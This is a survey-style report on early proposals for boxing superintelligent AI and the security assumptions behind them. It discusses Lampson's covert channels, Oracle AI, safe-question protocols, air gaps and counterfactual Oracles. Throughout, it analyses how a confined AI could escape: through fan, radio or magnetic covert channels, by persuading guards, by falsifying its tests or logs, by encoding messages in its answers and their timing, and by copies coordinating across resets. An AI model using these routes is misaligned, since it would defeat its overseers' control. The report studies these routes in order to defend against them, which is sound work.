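# Early proposals for confining superintelligent AI and their security assumptions

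## The confinement problem and how it reached AI safety

AI confinement means running an AI system inside a sealed environment so that people can study or use it without it being able to act on the outside world. It is also called AI boxing or AI containment, and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2017) uses all three terms as synonyms. The literature is mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual tasks at human level or above, and superintelligence, a system far better than any human at reaching its goals across most domains.

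The confinement problem predates worries about AI. Computer scientists encountered it in the early 1970s, when many users shared one machine and a customer might have to run somebody else's program on private data. Between 2012 and 2016, a small group of papers applied the problem and many of its remedies to superintelligent AI. Those remedies had been developed against human attackers and human-written programs, and much of the later debate has been about how many of them would work against a far more intelligent opponent.

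### Lampson's confinement problem

Butler Lampson, who worked at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, named the confinement problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), a three-page paper in the *Communications of the ACM*. The paper describes a customer with confidential data, a program called the service that can do something useful with the data, and an owner who supplies the program and charges for it. The customer has to give the service the data to get any work out of it, but the owner must not see the data.

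Protection systems of the day could already stop the service from opening files that the customer had not granted it, but they could not control what it did with data it had properly received. Lampson saw two ways the service could still harm the customer. It might do its job badly, in which case the customer could use the wrong outputs as evidence when claiming restitution. Or it might leak the data to the service's owner, generally without leaving any sign. He wanted a technical safeguard that would prevent any confined program from leaking data, even if some programs that worked unconfined would stop working.

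Some of the leaks he listed are obvious. The service can store the data and return them the next time its owner calls it, write them into a file in the owner's directory, or send a message to another program. It can also encode them in the bill, since the owner must get a copy.

Others are harder to see. Suppose the system forbids one program to write a file while another is reading it. The service either opens a file for reading or leaves it closed, and the owner's program then tries to open the same file for writing. A refusal signals a 1, and success signals a 0. Two more files act as clocks, letting the sender signal that a bit is ready and the receiver signal that it has arrived. The two programs can then pass a stream of bits without either writing data that the other reads. The service can also vary how much it calculates and how much it uses the disk, while a program running at the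 same time measures the changes in the machine's speed. This method is noisy and perhaps very slow, but Lampson pointed out that codes from information theory can transmit a message reliably however small the effect on the system is, provided it is not zero.

He sorted the leaks by the channel they use:

- Storage channels are the files, locks and other records that the supervisor keeps (the supervisor is the part of the operating system that runs the other programs). The service can write to them and an unconfined program can read them.
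- Legitimate channels are the ones the service is supposed to use, such as the bill.
- Covert channels are paths that nobody intended for information at all, such as the service's effect on the system's load.

Lampson's first rule, total isolation, would stop all of this by forbidding a confined program to call any other program, where a "call" is any transfer of control that the confined program causes. He thought the rule was sufficient but quite impractical. A program calls the supervisor whenever it reads from the disk or its turn on the processor ends, and the examples of the file lock and the system load show that even these seemingly harmless calls can leak information. His looser second rule, transitivity, lets a confined program call other programs, but they must also be confined unless the customer trusts them. The supervisor cannot be confined, so the customer has to trust it.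 That trust is justified only if the supervisor's designers have found and blocked every channel through it.

Lampson thought the number of such channels was large but finite, and he doubted that any rigorous method could identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. His examples covered the range of possibilities he had been able to think of, and he offered them as the basis for a plausibility argument rather than a proof.

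For the legitimate and covert channels he proposed masking, under which the customer determines everything that the confined program puts into them. For example, the customer calculates the bill from a published price list, and the service may only accept or reject the job. The supervisor enforces the same rule on covert channels by slowing the program down or generating spurious disk traffic. Because this can take substantial computing resources, a customer who will tolerate some leakage can instead limit the capacity of the covert channels, the greatest rate at which they can carry information reliably. To use the bill as an illustration, if it can show only *N* different amounts, it carries at most log₂ *N* bits. With 16 possible charges, the owner learns no more than 4 bits from each job, or 400 from a hundred jobs, regardless of the encoding. Such a limit applies only to channels that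 somebody has noticed.

### Chalmers and the leakproof singularity

Confinement had a bad reputation among writers on superintelligence before anyone described it in detail. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, whom Babcock and colleagues quote, called it "intrinsically impractical" in the long run. The philosopher David Chalmers started the discussion that led directly to the papers of 2012 when he introduced the idea of a "leakproof" singularity in a talk in October 2009. A blog report of the event, *The leakproof singularity* (2009), lists his conditions: create the AI in a simulated world, allow no "red pills" (the drug that lets people out of the simulation in the film *The Matrix*), give it no external input, and go slowly.

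Chalmers (2010) presented the full argument a year later in *The Singularity*. He used "singularity" for an explosion of intelligence in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. He distinguished AI of at least human level from AI+, which exceeds the most intelligent human, and from AI++, or superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He reasoned that even if designers had tried to make such systems benign, people would want to check before giving them free access to the world. Ideally, people would watch the systems in an environment from which nothing can leak out, then decide whether to release them.

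Confinement has to block information in both directions. An AI++ that can talk to people can tell them about the diseases it would cure if released, or use human psychology to work out which messages are likely to get it released. Even if it can't talk to them, a system that has read human texts could model its observers and behave in whatever way would lead them to release it. Information about people therefore must not leak in, but Chalmers noticed that some always will, because people design the environment and a clever enough system could draw inferences from its quirks.

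Preventing information from leaving the system's world fails for a simpler reason. A system that affects no one is of no use or interest. People must at least observe it, and doing so lets some information out, which affects them. Because these people can also release the system, what they observe can influence whether they do. Chalmers concluded that a truly leakproof singularity was impossible or at least pointless, and that an AI++ that wanted to leave would almost certainly succeed.

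The first step of this argument, that observing a system lets some information out, is true almost by definition. The second, that a superintelligence could use whatever gets out to bring about its own release, is less certain because it depends on how easily people can be swayed and how much the system can learn about them. Chalmers supported it with plausible reasoning and a reference to some informal role-playing experiments. He still saw a use for confinement in the early stages, AI and AI+. He expected that even imperfect confinement would allow at least an initial period of observation, and he thought it almost certainly safer than building the same systems with bodies.

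### From leaking data to escaping

In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2012), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, set out to formalise Chalmers's ideal using Lampson's vocabulary. He defined the AI confinement problem as the challenge of restricting an AI to an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, unless the confinement authority has approved the exchange. An AI that gets round this restriction has escaped, so a single unauthorised message counts as an escape even if the AI's code stays where it is. Later work also covers the AI's actions. Babcock and colleagues want barriers that stop an AGI from falsifying its own tests, planting dormant copies of itself in the firmware of devices, and breaking into computers on the internet.

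Much of Lampson's setting does not apply to confining an AI. In Lampson's problem, a person decides beforehand what data the service will steal, writes the method into its code, and waits outside to collect the data. A confined AI may be pursuing a goal of its own, with no accomplice outside. The usual reason for expecting hostility is the "basic AI drives" thesis, which holds that an advanced AI with almost any goal will pursue certain subgoals, including preserving itself and acquiring resources. An AI with those subgoals has a reason to resist its guards even if its makers gave it a harmless task. Babcock and colleagues acknowledge that this theoretical prediction may be false, but they use it as a rough upper bound on how difficult the problem could be.

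Even without an accomplice, the AI can act through the people who read its output. The legitimate channel carried little more than a bill in Lampson's note, but here it carries the answers that people built the system to obtain. Masking, which has the customer dictate the output, does not help. A customer can compute a bill from a price list, but people consult a superintelligence for answers they cannot compute, so output they could dictate would be of no use to them. Lampson also set aside the injury caused by a service that does its job badly, which is more serious with a superintelligence. He could leave it to a claim for restitution because wrong outputs are evidence. An operator may not be able to recognise a harmful answer from a system that knows far more, and restitution means little if the harm is large enough.

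Listing the channels through which a program could leak information is also less reliable when the program reasons as it runs, because it can look for a channel that no person has thought of. A conventional program leaks by the methods its author thought of, and a defender who has thought of the same methods can block them.

Lampson's fallback was to accept a small leak and cap its size. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, agrees that the cap holds however intelligent the sender is, since it is a property of the channel, but it no longer follows that a small leak does little harm. A program that reasons can pick out the most damaging item in a customer's record, which an ordinary program has no reason to do. If sender and receiver share enough background knowledge to settle on the same question without discussing it, such as whether the customer is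 likely to default on a loan, a single bit supplies the answer. Schroeder de Witt argues that before inferring little harm from a small leak, a designer has to show that the sender does not act strategically, that the two parties cannot converge on a damaging question, or that the channel carries less information than the answer to such a question contains.

That argument still assumes Lampson's setting, in which a service and its owner are on the same side, so it applies only partly to a boxed AI whose only readers are its guards. Its distinction between the number of bits sent and the harm they do still applies. If an operator asks whether a design is safe to build and acts on the reply, a false "yes" does harm with one bit and without an accomplice.

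### The three main papers

Yampolskiy's 2012 paper appeared in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which had published Chalmers's essay two years earlier. In it, he asked how humanity could benefit from a superintelligence while keeping it confined. He found shortcomings in the existing solutions and proposed a protocol built on "safe questions", claiming only that it might delay the harmful effects of a singularity. In *The AI containment problem*, a later essay for general readers, he calls long-term and secure confinement unlikely and hopes only to give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution.

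In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined the Oracle AI, a confined AI that affects the world only by answering questions. Controlling a superintelligence in general had proved harder than expected, and they asked whether an Oracle would be easier to control than an AI free to act. After critiquing the available control methods, they concluded that an Oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous.

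In *The AGI Containment Problem*, written for the Ninth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence in New York in July 2016, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) focused more on testing than on getting answers from a superintelligence. A prudent team will test an AGI before using it, but testing a system at or above human level may itself be dangerous. The team therefore needs a container that works on systems whose motives and abilities it does not yet know. The paper describes this approach as feasible but needing much more work. A year later, in the *Guidelines*, Babcock and colleagues agreed with the sceptics that containment is not a long-term solution. They described it as a tool for developing AGIs with more robust safety properties that would not need a container.

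### What a safeguard assumes about the attacker

Each of these papers considers an opponent that may outthink its guards, so any safeguard should be judged by how much it depends on limits to the opponent's abilities. None of the three papers uses the classification that follows, which was made for this report.

An intelligence-independent guarantee rests on physical or mathematical limits, so it holds however intelligent the confined program is. For example, even a skilled burglar cannot steal card numbers from a shop that never receives them. Lampson's limit on the information a program can leak through its bill is also intelligence-independent, because a bill with sixteen possible amounts can carry at most four bits.

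A conditional guarantee can fail if people make errors in building or operating the safeguard. The standard example is the one-time pad, a cipher that combines each bit of a message with one bit of a random key. If the key is truly random, secret, as long as the message and never reused, the coded text gives an eavesdropper no information about the contents, however much computing power the eavesdropper has, because every possible message of that length has a key that would have produced the same text. But if a clerk uses one key for two messages, the eavesdropper can combine the two coded texts to cancel out the key. This leaves the difference between the messages, which is often enough to read both. The proof is still correct, but it doesn't cover reused keys. Designers' errors matter more than usual when the safeguard confines an AI, because the AI may be better at finding them than the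 designers were.

The remaining safeguards depend on the attacker's abilities being limited in some way, such as in computing power. A password of eight lower-case letters has about 209 billion possibilities. Trying them all takes more than six years at a thousand guesses a second, but only about 21 seconds at ten billion a second.

Another is knowledge. A spare key under a flowerpot protects a house only from people who do not know which flowerpot.

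Skill at finding flaws is a separate matter, because an attacker with plenty of computing power and full documentation can still miss a mistake in the code. Web browsers run code from unfamiliar pages inside a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep it away from the rest of the machine, and users have to hope that engineers will find and repair the holes before criminals do. Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of software vulnerabilities and found that every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they looked at had had critical flaws discovered within the previous two years. They thought people could probably find and fix all the flaws that are easy enough for a person to find, but they saw no reason to expect the result to withstand an intelligence greater than human.

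The last bound is on persuasion. A bank's telephone clerk who resets passwords is a safeguard against callers whose stories are not good enough.

Many safeguards depend on more than one of these limits. If a cash machine keeps the card after three wrong codes, computing power won't help a thief guess the code, but if a clerk will issue a new one over the telephone, the account's security depends on how hard the clerk is to persuade. A safeguard therefore counts here as no stronger than the weakest assumption it needs. Safeguards in the bounded group can still be useful. Chalmers expected an imperfect seal to hold for a time against systems near the human level, and a lock that stops every human burglar may well stop an early AGI. How long it would keep working depends on how quickly the system's abilities grow, and Babcock and colleagues reported that experts disagreed considerably about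 that.

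## Physical isolation and covert channels

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom wanted an Oracle to run on a single, well-defined substrate, such as one set of circuits in one room, with no robot arm or other manipulator. They would enclose the machine in a Faraday cage and a bunker, with explosives to destroy it if it began to break out.

Confining the program to one machine lets the guards watch it and switch it off in one place, which they could not do if it ran on rented computers around the world. The Faraday cage, an enclosure of metal mesh or plate, keeps radio waves from passing in or out. The bunker blocks forced entry and escape, and the explosives are a last resort.

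### The inertness rule

The three authors also gave the rule that the "dumber" and more inert a precaution is, the safer it is. An AI might take control of an automated guard or persuade a human one, but it cannot do either to a slab of concrete. By this rule the explosives are weaker than they seem. The charge is inert, but a sensor or a person has to set it off, and an AI might deceive either of them.

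Part of the protection a wall provides does not depend on how intelligent the confined AI is. The energy needed to break through two metres of concrete depends on the concrete, and a computer with no manipulators cannot apply that energy, whatever it works out about mathematics or human psychology. A superintelligence might discover physics that people do not know, but it would still need equipment to use the discovery. The wall as a whole guarantees confinement only if the builders left no gaps.

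The guarantee also covers only escapes that require breaking through the wall. Cables and pipes run through the concrete to supply the computer with electricity and cooling, and the operators need a screen or a door to get its answers. Sound, heat and magnetic fields may also pass through. The machine can therefore send a message out even if the wall holds it in place, and Yampolskiy counts that as an escape.

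### Signals from a sealed machine

Yampolskiy illustrated Lampson's covert channels with the example of an AI that controls its processor's cooling fan and uses it to send hidden signals in Morse code. Hot Air's *To avoid doom, humanity must build a prison for dangerous artificial intelligence* (2012), a repost of a press article, proposed preventing this by running the AI inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that limits its access to the real hardware. This may not be enough, because a program that cannot control the fan directly can still make the processor work harder, and on most computers the fan speeds up when the processor gets hot.

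Four years later, Mordechai Guri's group at Ben-Gurion University in Israel demonstrated the fan channel, which had been a thought experiment. *Fansmitter* (2016) describes a program that sent data from a desktop computer to a smartphone in an ordinary workplace through the noise of the computer's fans. It sent up to 15 bits a minute and worked at up to eight metres. At that rate, a 256-bit encryption key takes about 17 minutes to send, while a gigabyte would take roughly a thousand years.

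Radio can also carry data out of an isolated computer. In the 2016 slides for *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock cited GSMem as an example. This program, from the same group, reads and writes a computer's memory in a pattern that produces radio interference at mobile-phone frequencies. Guri, Kachlon and colleagues (2015), in *GSMem*, picked up the signal with a modified but otherwise standard phone at distances of 1 to 5.5 metres. With a dedicated receiver, which they describe as affordable, the range was more than 30 metres.

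A Faraday cage should stop GSMem, but low-frequency magnetic fields pass through the metal, which is why a compass still works inside a cage. In *ODINI*, Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2018) varied a processor's workload to control the magnetic field around it and read the signal with a sensor outside the shielding. They reported a maximum rate of 40 bits a second and a maximum range of 1 to 1.5 metres. Their program needed no special privileges and also worked from inside a virtual machine. The range is short because the field falls with the cube of the distance from the source, so a sensor twice as far away receives an eighth of the strength. Empty space is a passive precaution, and a few metres of it around the cage protect against this attack better than the metal does.

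*Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024) surveys a decade of such work, including channels that use indicator lights, heat, vibration and the power supply. Researchers devised many of these to get around a particular defence. They used fans and hard drives when administrators disabled loudspeakers, and magnetic fields when shielding blocked radio. Lampson doubted that anyone could list every channel even in software. Human researchers have kept finding new physical channels, so there is little reason to think a superintelligence would find no others.

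The defences in the survey also have limits. Monitoring for odd emissions produces many false alarms because ordinary equipment emits noise too, and malware with high privileges can bypass monitoring software on the computer itself. Shielding, soundproofing and vibration damping are more like the concrete wall, because they don't depend on recognising a signal.

### Why noise does not close a channel

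It is tempting to dismiss these channels because they are faint and unreliable. Suppose that a confined program sends one signal a second, either a 0 or a 1, and that the receiver reads 40% of them wrongly. Pure guessing would get 50% wrong. If the errors are independent of one another and equally likely for 0s and 1s, the capacity of the channel, in bits per signal, is

C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

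Here *p* is the chance of an error, and H(*p*), the binary entropy, measures how much uncertainty the errors add to each signal. For *p* = 0.4, H is 0.529 + 0.442 = 0.971, so the capacity is about 0.029 bits a second. That comes to about 2,500 bits a day, or about 310 letters at eight bits each.

A program can get a message through a noisy channel by repeating each bit. If it sends each bit 101 times and the receiver takes the majority value, the receiver gets about 2% of the bits wrong. With 501 repetitions, the error rate falls below one in 100,000. Repetition is slow, but better codes can make errors as rare as the sender likes at any transmission rate below the channel's capacity.

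Noise closes the channel only when the receiver does no better than chance. At a 49% error rate, about 25 bits a day still get through. Near chance, capacity is roughly proportional to the square of the receiver's advantage over guessing, so halving that advantage cuts the flow to about a quarter.

However intelligent an AI is, it cannot send more than 2,500 bits a day through this channel, provided the figure of 40% is accurate. That figure depends on the receiver as well as the room. A phone lost the GSMem signal after a few metres, but better equipment could still read it at 30 metres, so a designer who measures the noise with a poor microphone will underestimate the channel's capacity. As Schroeder de Witt argued, even a small number of bits can do more than a small amount of harm.

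### Removing the receiver

In the GSMem, Fansmitter and ODINI experiments, the researchers wrote the transmitting program and also supplied a receiver set up to detect its signal. The results show that the physical effects exist and can carry data, but not that an AI without an accomplice could use them. Such an AI would have to find a listener and a code that the listener recognises, though Morse code is at least a plausible choice for reaching a stranger.

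Designers can target the receiving end of a covert channel by banning phones from the building, searching for hidden sensors, and leaving an empty zone wider than the range of any known channel. This is often easier than stopping a computer from emitting signals, because its processor's power draw has to vary as it does useful work.

Designers still have to know what can act as a receiver. Guri's survey describes an attack in which two computers without microphones exchanged data by ultrasound, because a loudspeaker can also pick up sound. In another, two computers side by side communicated by heat. Two AI systems tested in the same room might therefore receive each other's signals. An overseer could pose as one of them to check for a channel, but Schroeder de Witt warns that this test fails once the systems can authenticate each other's messages.

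### Air gaps

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer, or a group of computers, and the outside world. It follows the inertness rule closely, since a missing cable has no software flaws. In the slides for *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock accepts that without a physical connection there is no attack surface, meaning nothing for an attacker to probe, but predicts that developers will run all AGI experiments on networked computers anyway because they need to get work done. The likely compromise, according to the slides, is to use routers that restrict where messages to and from the AGI can travel.

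*The AGI Containment Problem* argues that an air gap makes development significantly harder, and that developers who run into a technical problem may create a connection to get around it. It also identifies radio emissions as a problem, since the technology for suppressing them exists but is used mainly by the military.

The last objection is that even a perfect air gap would not stop an AGI from tampering with its tests or with firmware, the low-level software stored in devices such as disks. If the AGI falsified its logs, the researchers might conclude that it was safe and remove the air gap themselves. The same paper proposed a layered container that includes software protections against such tampering.

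The history of air-gapped networks supports the worry about people, because malware has crossed the gap when somebody carried it. Guri counts more than 17 known sets of malicious tools aimed at such networks. One of them, Agent.btz, got into a classified United States military network on removable drives in 2008. The Department of Defense then banned removable flash drives on government computers.

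*Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) explains why inspections miss disks and drives as a route across an air gap. An inspector who looks for connections correctly finds none, but needs to count every route by which these media ever cross the gap, including those not in use that day. Because the defenders carry the media, they control when crossings happen and can reduce their exposure by making them rarer. The paper identifies undeclared routes and inspections that come too late as the remaining dangers. Even an unintelligent AI can benefit from an undeclared route, and a persuasive AI might get somebody to create one.

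Recent plans for protecting advanced models are meant to allow ordinary work behind an air gap. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes an air-gapped network for training, research and internal use, which may link several data centres and remote offices over encrypted lines. The network contains "weight enclaves", which are more isolated areas for systems with direct access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces). Each enclave's outgoing bandwidth is limited, and larger transfers must travel on encrypted physical media. When AI models run experiments themselves, they do so in confined environments outside the enclaves.

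The bandwidth limit is a version of Lampson's cap, and it protects large amounts of data well. At a megabit a second, a terabyte of weights would take about three months to leave, but a short message would still leave almost instantly. The physical media reintroduce the carried disk. The standard leaves open whether training spread over several sites could work with one such exchange a day.

### Sealing a data centre's traffic

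A data centre that serves customers cannot have a complete air gap. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a gateway for such a data centre. They assume an international agreement on AI, under which an inspector wants to know that the operator is not running undeclared computations and sending out the results. The gateway is meant to guard against the operator rather than the AI, but as in AI confinement, it has to stop hidden messages in permitted traffic.

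All traffic passes through the gateway in small packets. The sender can normally fill in some fields of each packet's header freely, and could use them to hide data. The gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers that the operator and the inspector generate jointly, so neither can choose them. It then releases the packets on a fixed schedule, which removes most of the information that their timing could carry. Finally, it computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the contents. The inspector receives only the hashes, but can later demand the original data and have a separate facility rerun the computation to check that the outputs match.

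Passive optical splitters give each side a copy of the relevant signals, so neither has to trust the other's processors. Cankaya and colleagues describe this as trusting the physics of light, which applies the inertness rule to a network.

The largest remaining channel is the AI's own output. Small rounding differences can change the text when a computation is rerun, so the inspector has to tolerate some mismatches. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves room for about 0.1 hidden bits per token (a word or part of one), compared with a theoretical maximum of about 17 without checks. In a data centre with 200,000 processors, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that amounts to 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The estimate assumes full use of the data centre and an attacker who controls every output. Exactly reproducible computation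 would remove most of this channel, and they cite evidence that it is becoming practical. An attacker could also fake hardware failures and encode a message in the timing of when an answer breaks off. This would yield only about 1,000 bits a day, less than the noisy signal in the example above.

The design still assumes that guards monitor the building and that the gateway is the only way out, and it does not address radio, power-line or thermal signals. The facility that reruns the computations also needs physical monitoring. The gateway does not limit hidden messages coming in. This matters more for confining an AI than for inspecting an operator, because Chalmers wanted to keep information about people from reaching the system. Nobody has yet validated the whole arrangement in practice.

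Cankaya and colleagues think it is probably futile to try to stop every bit from leaving a data centre. Their concern is a secret computation inside it whose result is small enough to send through whatever channel remains. To detect such a computation, they would monitor the processors' workload and the traffic between processors, as well as the traffic leaving the building.

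## Restricting the questions asked and the answers given

Even an Oracle in a perfectly sealed building has to send answers to its operators, so several early proposals limit what people may ask it and how much it can send back. Yampolskiy built his 2012 protocol on these limits. He allowed only "safe questions" with restricted answers because he thought open-ended questions would expose people to social engineering, the manipulation of whoever guards or uses a system.

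### Safe questions

A thread on the forum LessWrong, *link ai boxing is news somehow*, quotes the core of the protocol. Yampolskiy defines a safe question as one that a human could answer without help from a superintelligence. In his example, a scientist has two potential cures for cancer. Each would take about three years to develop and test, and the scientist thinks they are equally likely to work. The scientist asks the AI which to try first. If the scientist starts with the wrong one, humanity still gets a cure, but three years later.

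Yampolskiy gives three reasons why this question is safe. First, each answer is equally likely to be correct. Second, the scientist could find the answer unaided, so the AI's help, like a lucky guess, speeds up the work without changing the outcome. Third, the answer fits in a single bit, which makes it hard to hide another message in it. A group of experts can review each proposed question. All supervision, maintenance and communication would go through unintelligent programs with no option to release the AI.

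If exactly one of the two cures works, a correct answer produces it in three years and a wrong answer in six. Choosing by coin toss would take four and a half years on average, so an honest AI saves a year and a half and a hostile one adds the same amount. Three more years without a cure for cancer would be a serious harm, but people know the worst case before they ask. The AI can only choose between two plans that people wrote and were prepared to follow. If it could describe a cure in its own words, it might include something that nobody understood.

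This protection depends heavily on which options people offer. Suppose both treatments would cure cancer, but one also causes slow damage that the trials would miss. The AI could recommend the harmful one, and the scientist, having found a cure, might never test the other. The AI would have changed the outcome through a question that seemed to meet all the conditions. The expert reviewers are supposed to catch such cases, but they may know much less about the treatments than the AI.

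### What "verifiably secure" covers

Yampolskiy believed his protocol was "verifiably secure against information leaking" even if the AI had a full description of it. This standard resembles Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography, which is that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

The claim is sound for the number of bits, because an AI that knows it can send only one of two symbols still has only those two to choose from. Yampolskiy makes this guarantee conditional on people implementing the protocol correctly. The LessWrong post *link ai boxing is news somehow*, which quotes him, objects that an AI can also game an unintelligent program. That objection is fair for a large program, but a filter that passes one bit and discards everything else can be small enough for engineers to check every case.

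The claim is too strong if it means that no unauthorised information can get out. Nobody can tell from a "yes" whether the AI chose it because it was true or because it was part of a message. At five bits per letter, twenty yes/no answers are enough to spell a four-letter word. Answers chosen to spell a word would be wrong about half the time, and somebody would have to know the code. Yampolskiy's remark that a single bit makes messages hard to hide is closer to what the protocol can achieve.

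The protocol also does little to limit the information the AI receives. The AI needs to know a lot of medicine to choose between two cancer treatments, and it learns something about the people asking from the question itself. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to *Thinking inside the box*, ranks limits on input below several other ways of restricting what an Oracle can know or communicate. A superintelligence could infer far more from a question than the people asking it realise, so they can't measure how much they have revealed.

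### Counting the bits

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered a similar restriction, which they called throttling. A throttled Oracle might reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". The third option lets it decline a question that has no yes-or-no answer, but also gives it another symbol for encoding a message. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes throttling as very useful, though mainly because it would make a successful social engineering attack take considerably longer.

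If each of *n* answers can take *k* different values, the Oracle can choose among *k*ⁿ sequences, which is *n* log₂ *k* bits. For twenty answers, the totals are:

| Form of each answer | Possible sequences | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1,048,576 | 20 |
| Yes, no or undetermined | 3,486,784,401 | 31.7 |
| Yes or no, sent in any one of 60 seconds | about 3.8 × 10⁴¹ | 138 |
| A probability from 0.000 to 0.999 | 10⁶⁰ | 199 |

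*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* points out that a more detailed answer may save some follow-up questions. But one probability given to three decimal places carries as much information as about six answers chosen from three options each.

The timing of an answer can carry more information than the answer itself. An Oracle that chooses when to reply within a minute can send almost seven bits with a single "yes". To prevent this, a simple device can hold every answer and release it at a fixed time. If the Oracle can also fail to reply, silence becomes a third possible answer, and twenty yes/no questions can carry 31.7 bits instead of 20. The device can restore the 20-bit limit by replacing every missing reply with "no".

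The philosopher Toby Ord suggested resetting the Oracle to its original state after each answer. The Oracle then cannot remember its last answer and has trouble building on it. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* ranks this as the most useful measure after throttling because it prevents some kinds of long-term plan.

Resetting the AI doesn't reduce the number of bits that reach the readers, who remember earlier answers and may reveal them to later copies, for example by mentioning the answer to question 11 in question 12. A reset also doesn't rule out cooperation between successive copies. Because they all start in the same state and reason in the same way, they might arrive at the same plan without communicating. If each question carries a date or a number, a copy could work out which part of a longer message to send, though it would do so only if it cared about what happened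 after its own answer.

### From few bits to little harm

A limit on how many bits the Oracle can output holds however intelligent it is, but does not by itself limit harm. If a laboratory uses twenty yes/no answers to direct its research, the Oracle selects one of 1,048,576 research programmes. The experts who approved the questions looked at each pair of options but could not have examined every combination.

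Schroeder de Witt explains the difference between the two limits in his argument about strategic confinement. He starts with Lampson's customer, who could protect herself by calculating the bill. He then supposes that the billing routine is inside an old proprietary program that she can neither inspect nor run, and that she can tell only whether a bill is roughly plausible. Her only remaining protection is a limit on the leak, equal to the hidden channel's capacity per bill times the number of bills.

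Next, he supposes that the service and its owner can reason, so they can settle on the same damaging question without discussing it. Game theorists call a choice that stands out to both sides a Schelling point. For example, two people who have to meet in an unfamiliar city but haven't agreed on a place might both go to the main railway station. Settling on the question uses none of the channel's capacity, which leaves all of it for the answer. Halving the capacity per bill may then do little to reduce the harm.

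Schroeder de Witt accepts that this can be compared to ordinary data compression, with shared knowledge acting as the codebook, and points out that Lampson's limit already allowed for any code. He is concerned that a strategic sender chooses which information to keep based on how much damage it will do. He also acknowledges that earlier work on quantitative information flow measured leaks by their value to an adversary. The model in that work fixes in advance what the adversary values, whereas strategic agents can choose the most useful fact themselves.

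In his view, therefore, a designer can conclude that a small leak will do little harm only if the sender is not strategic, the two parties cannot settle on the same damaging question, or the channel carries less than the entropy of that question, which is the average amount of information in its answer.

The entropy condition is easy to meet when an attacker needs a large part of a record to do harm. A leak of 400 bits reveals very little of a medical file containing a million bits of unpredictable data. But if the harm comes from learning whether a customer has a diagnosis that affects one in a hundred, the answer contains only about 0.08 bits on average, so a designer would have to close the channel almost completely.

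More capable overseers may not solve the problem. Schroeder de Witt argues that they would mainly get better at monitoring and reducing capacity, while more capable agents would get better at using whatever capacity remained. His note contains no experiment. It cites studies in which language models converged on shared conventions in coordination games. These studies make tacit agreement between models plausible, but they do not show models choosing the most damaging fact in a confidential record and leaking it.

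Because an Oracle's human readers are not its accomplices, the full argument applies only if several Oracles work together, copies of one Oracle cooperate across resets, or an outsider wants to help. A false "yes" can still harm honest readers, and none of the three conditions gives much protection against that: nobody can assume that a superintelligence is not strategic, the operators and the Oracle agree on the question because the operators wrote it, and reducing the channel's capacity below the information in the answer would protect the operators but deny them a reliable answer. Any limit on harm must therefore come from how people use the answer. Schroeder de Witt likewise says that a security argument must consider which outcomes the remaining communication makes possible.

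People can limit those outcomes by asking questions whose answers they can check. Suppose an Oracle has to find the smaller of the two prime factors of a very large number. A short program can test the reply by division and reject a wrong one. The correct reply may be a thousand bits long, but only one reply will pass, so the Oracle can't hide another message in it. The Oracle can choose only whether to answer correctly, and that choice carries one bit.

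Allowing mathematical proofs as answers is less restrictive. A program can check a proof, but the same theorem usually has many valid proofs, and an Oracle could hide a message in its choice among them. There is rarely a quick way to check answers to questions about medicine or politics, although operators can check a sample of them.

Asking about decisions that people can reverse also helps. If an Oracle recommends the worse of two warehouse layouts, the staff can move the shelves back, but no one can recall a virus after it has been released. Even a reversible decision is safe only if people notice the mistake before the damage spreads.

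### The counterfactual Oracle

Limiting an Oracle's answers does not give it an incentive to answer honestly. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed two designs that change the Oracle's incentives. They assumed perfect physical confinement and an arbitrarily intelligent Oracle that tries to maximise a reward. They also assumed that at least one possible output would lead people to release the Oracle and that release would bring it the greatest possible reward, so an ordinary Oracle would choose that output.

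Shutting the Oracle down before anyone reads its answer would remove its reason to manipulate readers. But without a reward for correct answers, it would also have no reason to be useful. The counterfactual Oracle avoids this problem because it is rewarded for correct answers, but only when nobody reads them.

After the Oracle produces an answer, one of two things happens. Usually, the operators shut it down with a reward of zero and then read the answer. Occasionally, with some small probability, an automatic system hides the answer from everyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure. The system waits for the event in question, compares the result with the hidden answer, and rewards the Oracle for accuracy. The reward is

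R = I_E × S(F, o).

Here F is the quantity the operators asked about, such as a company's share price in three months, and *o* is the Oracle's answer. I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, a way of scoring forecasts in which reporting the true expected value earns the best expected score. One example is −(F − *o*)². If a price is equally likely to be 10 or 20, an answer of 15 is always off by 5 and scores −25. An answer of 10 is exactly right half the time and off by 10 the other half, so it averages −50.

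The Oracle gains nothing by manipulating people, because its reward is already fixed at zero if they read the answer, and an answer they do not read cannot influence them. Its best strategy is therefore to predict what will happen if nobody sees the prediction. A flood damage forecast made this way would be a useful warning of what to expect if nobody acted on it.

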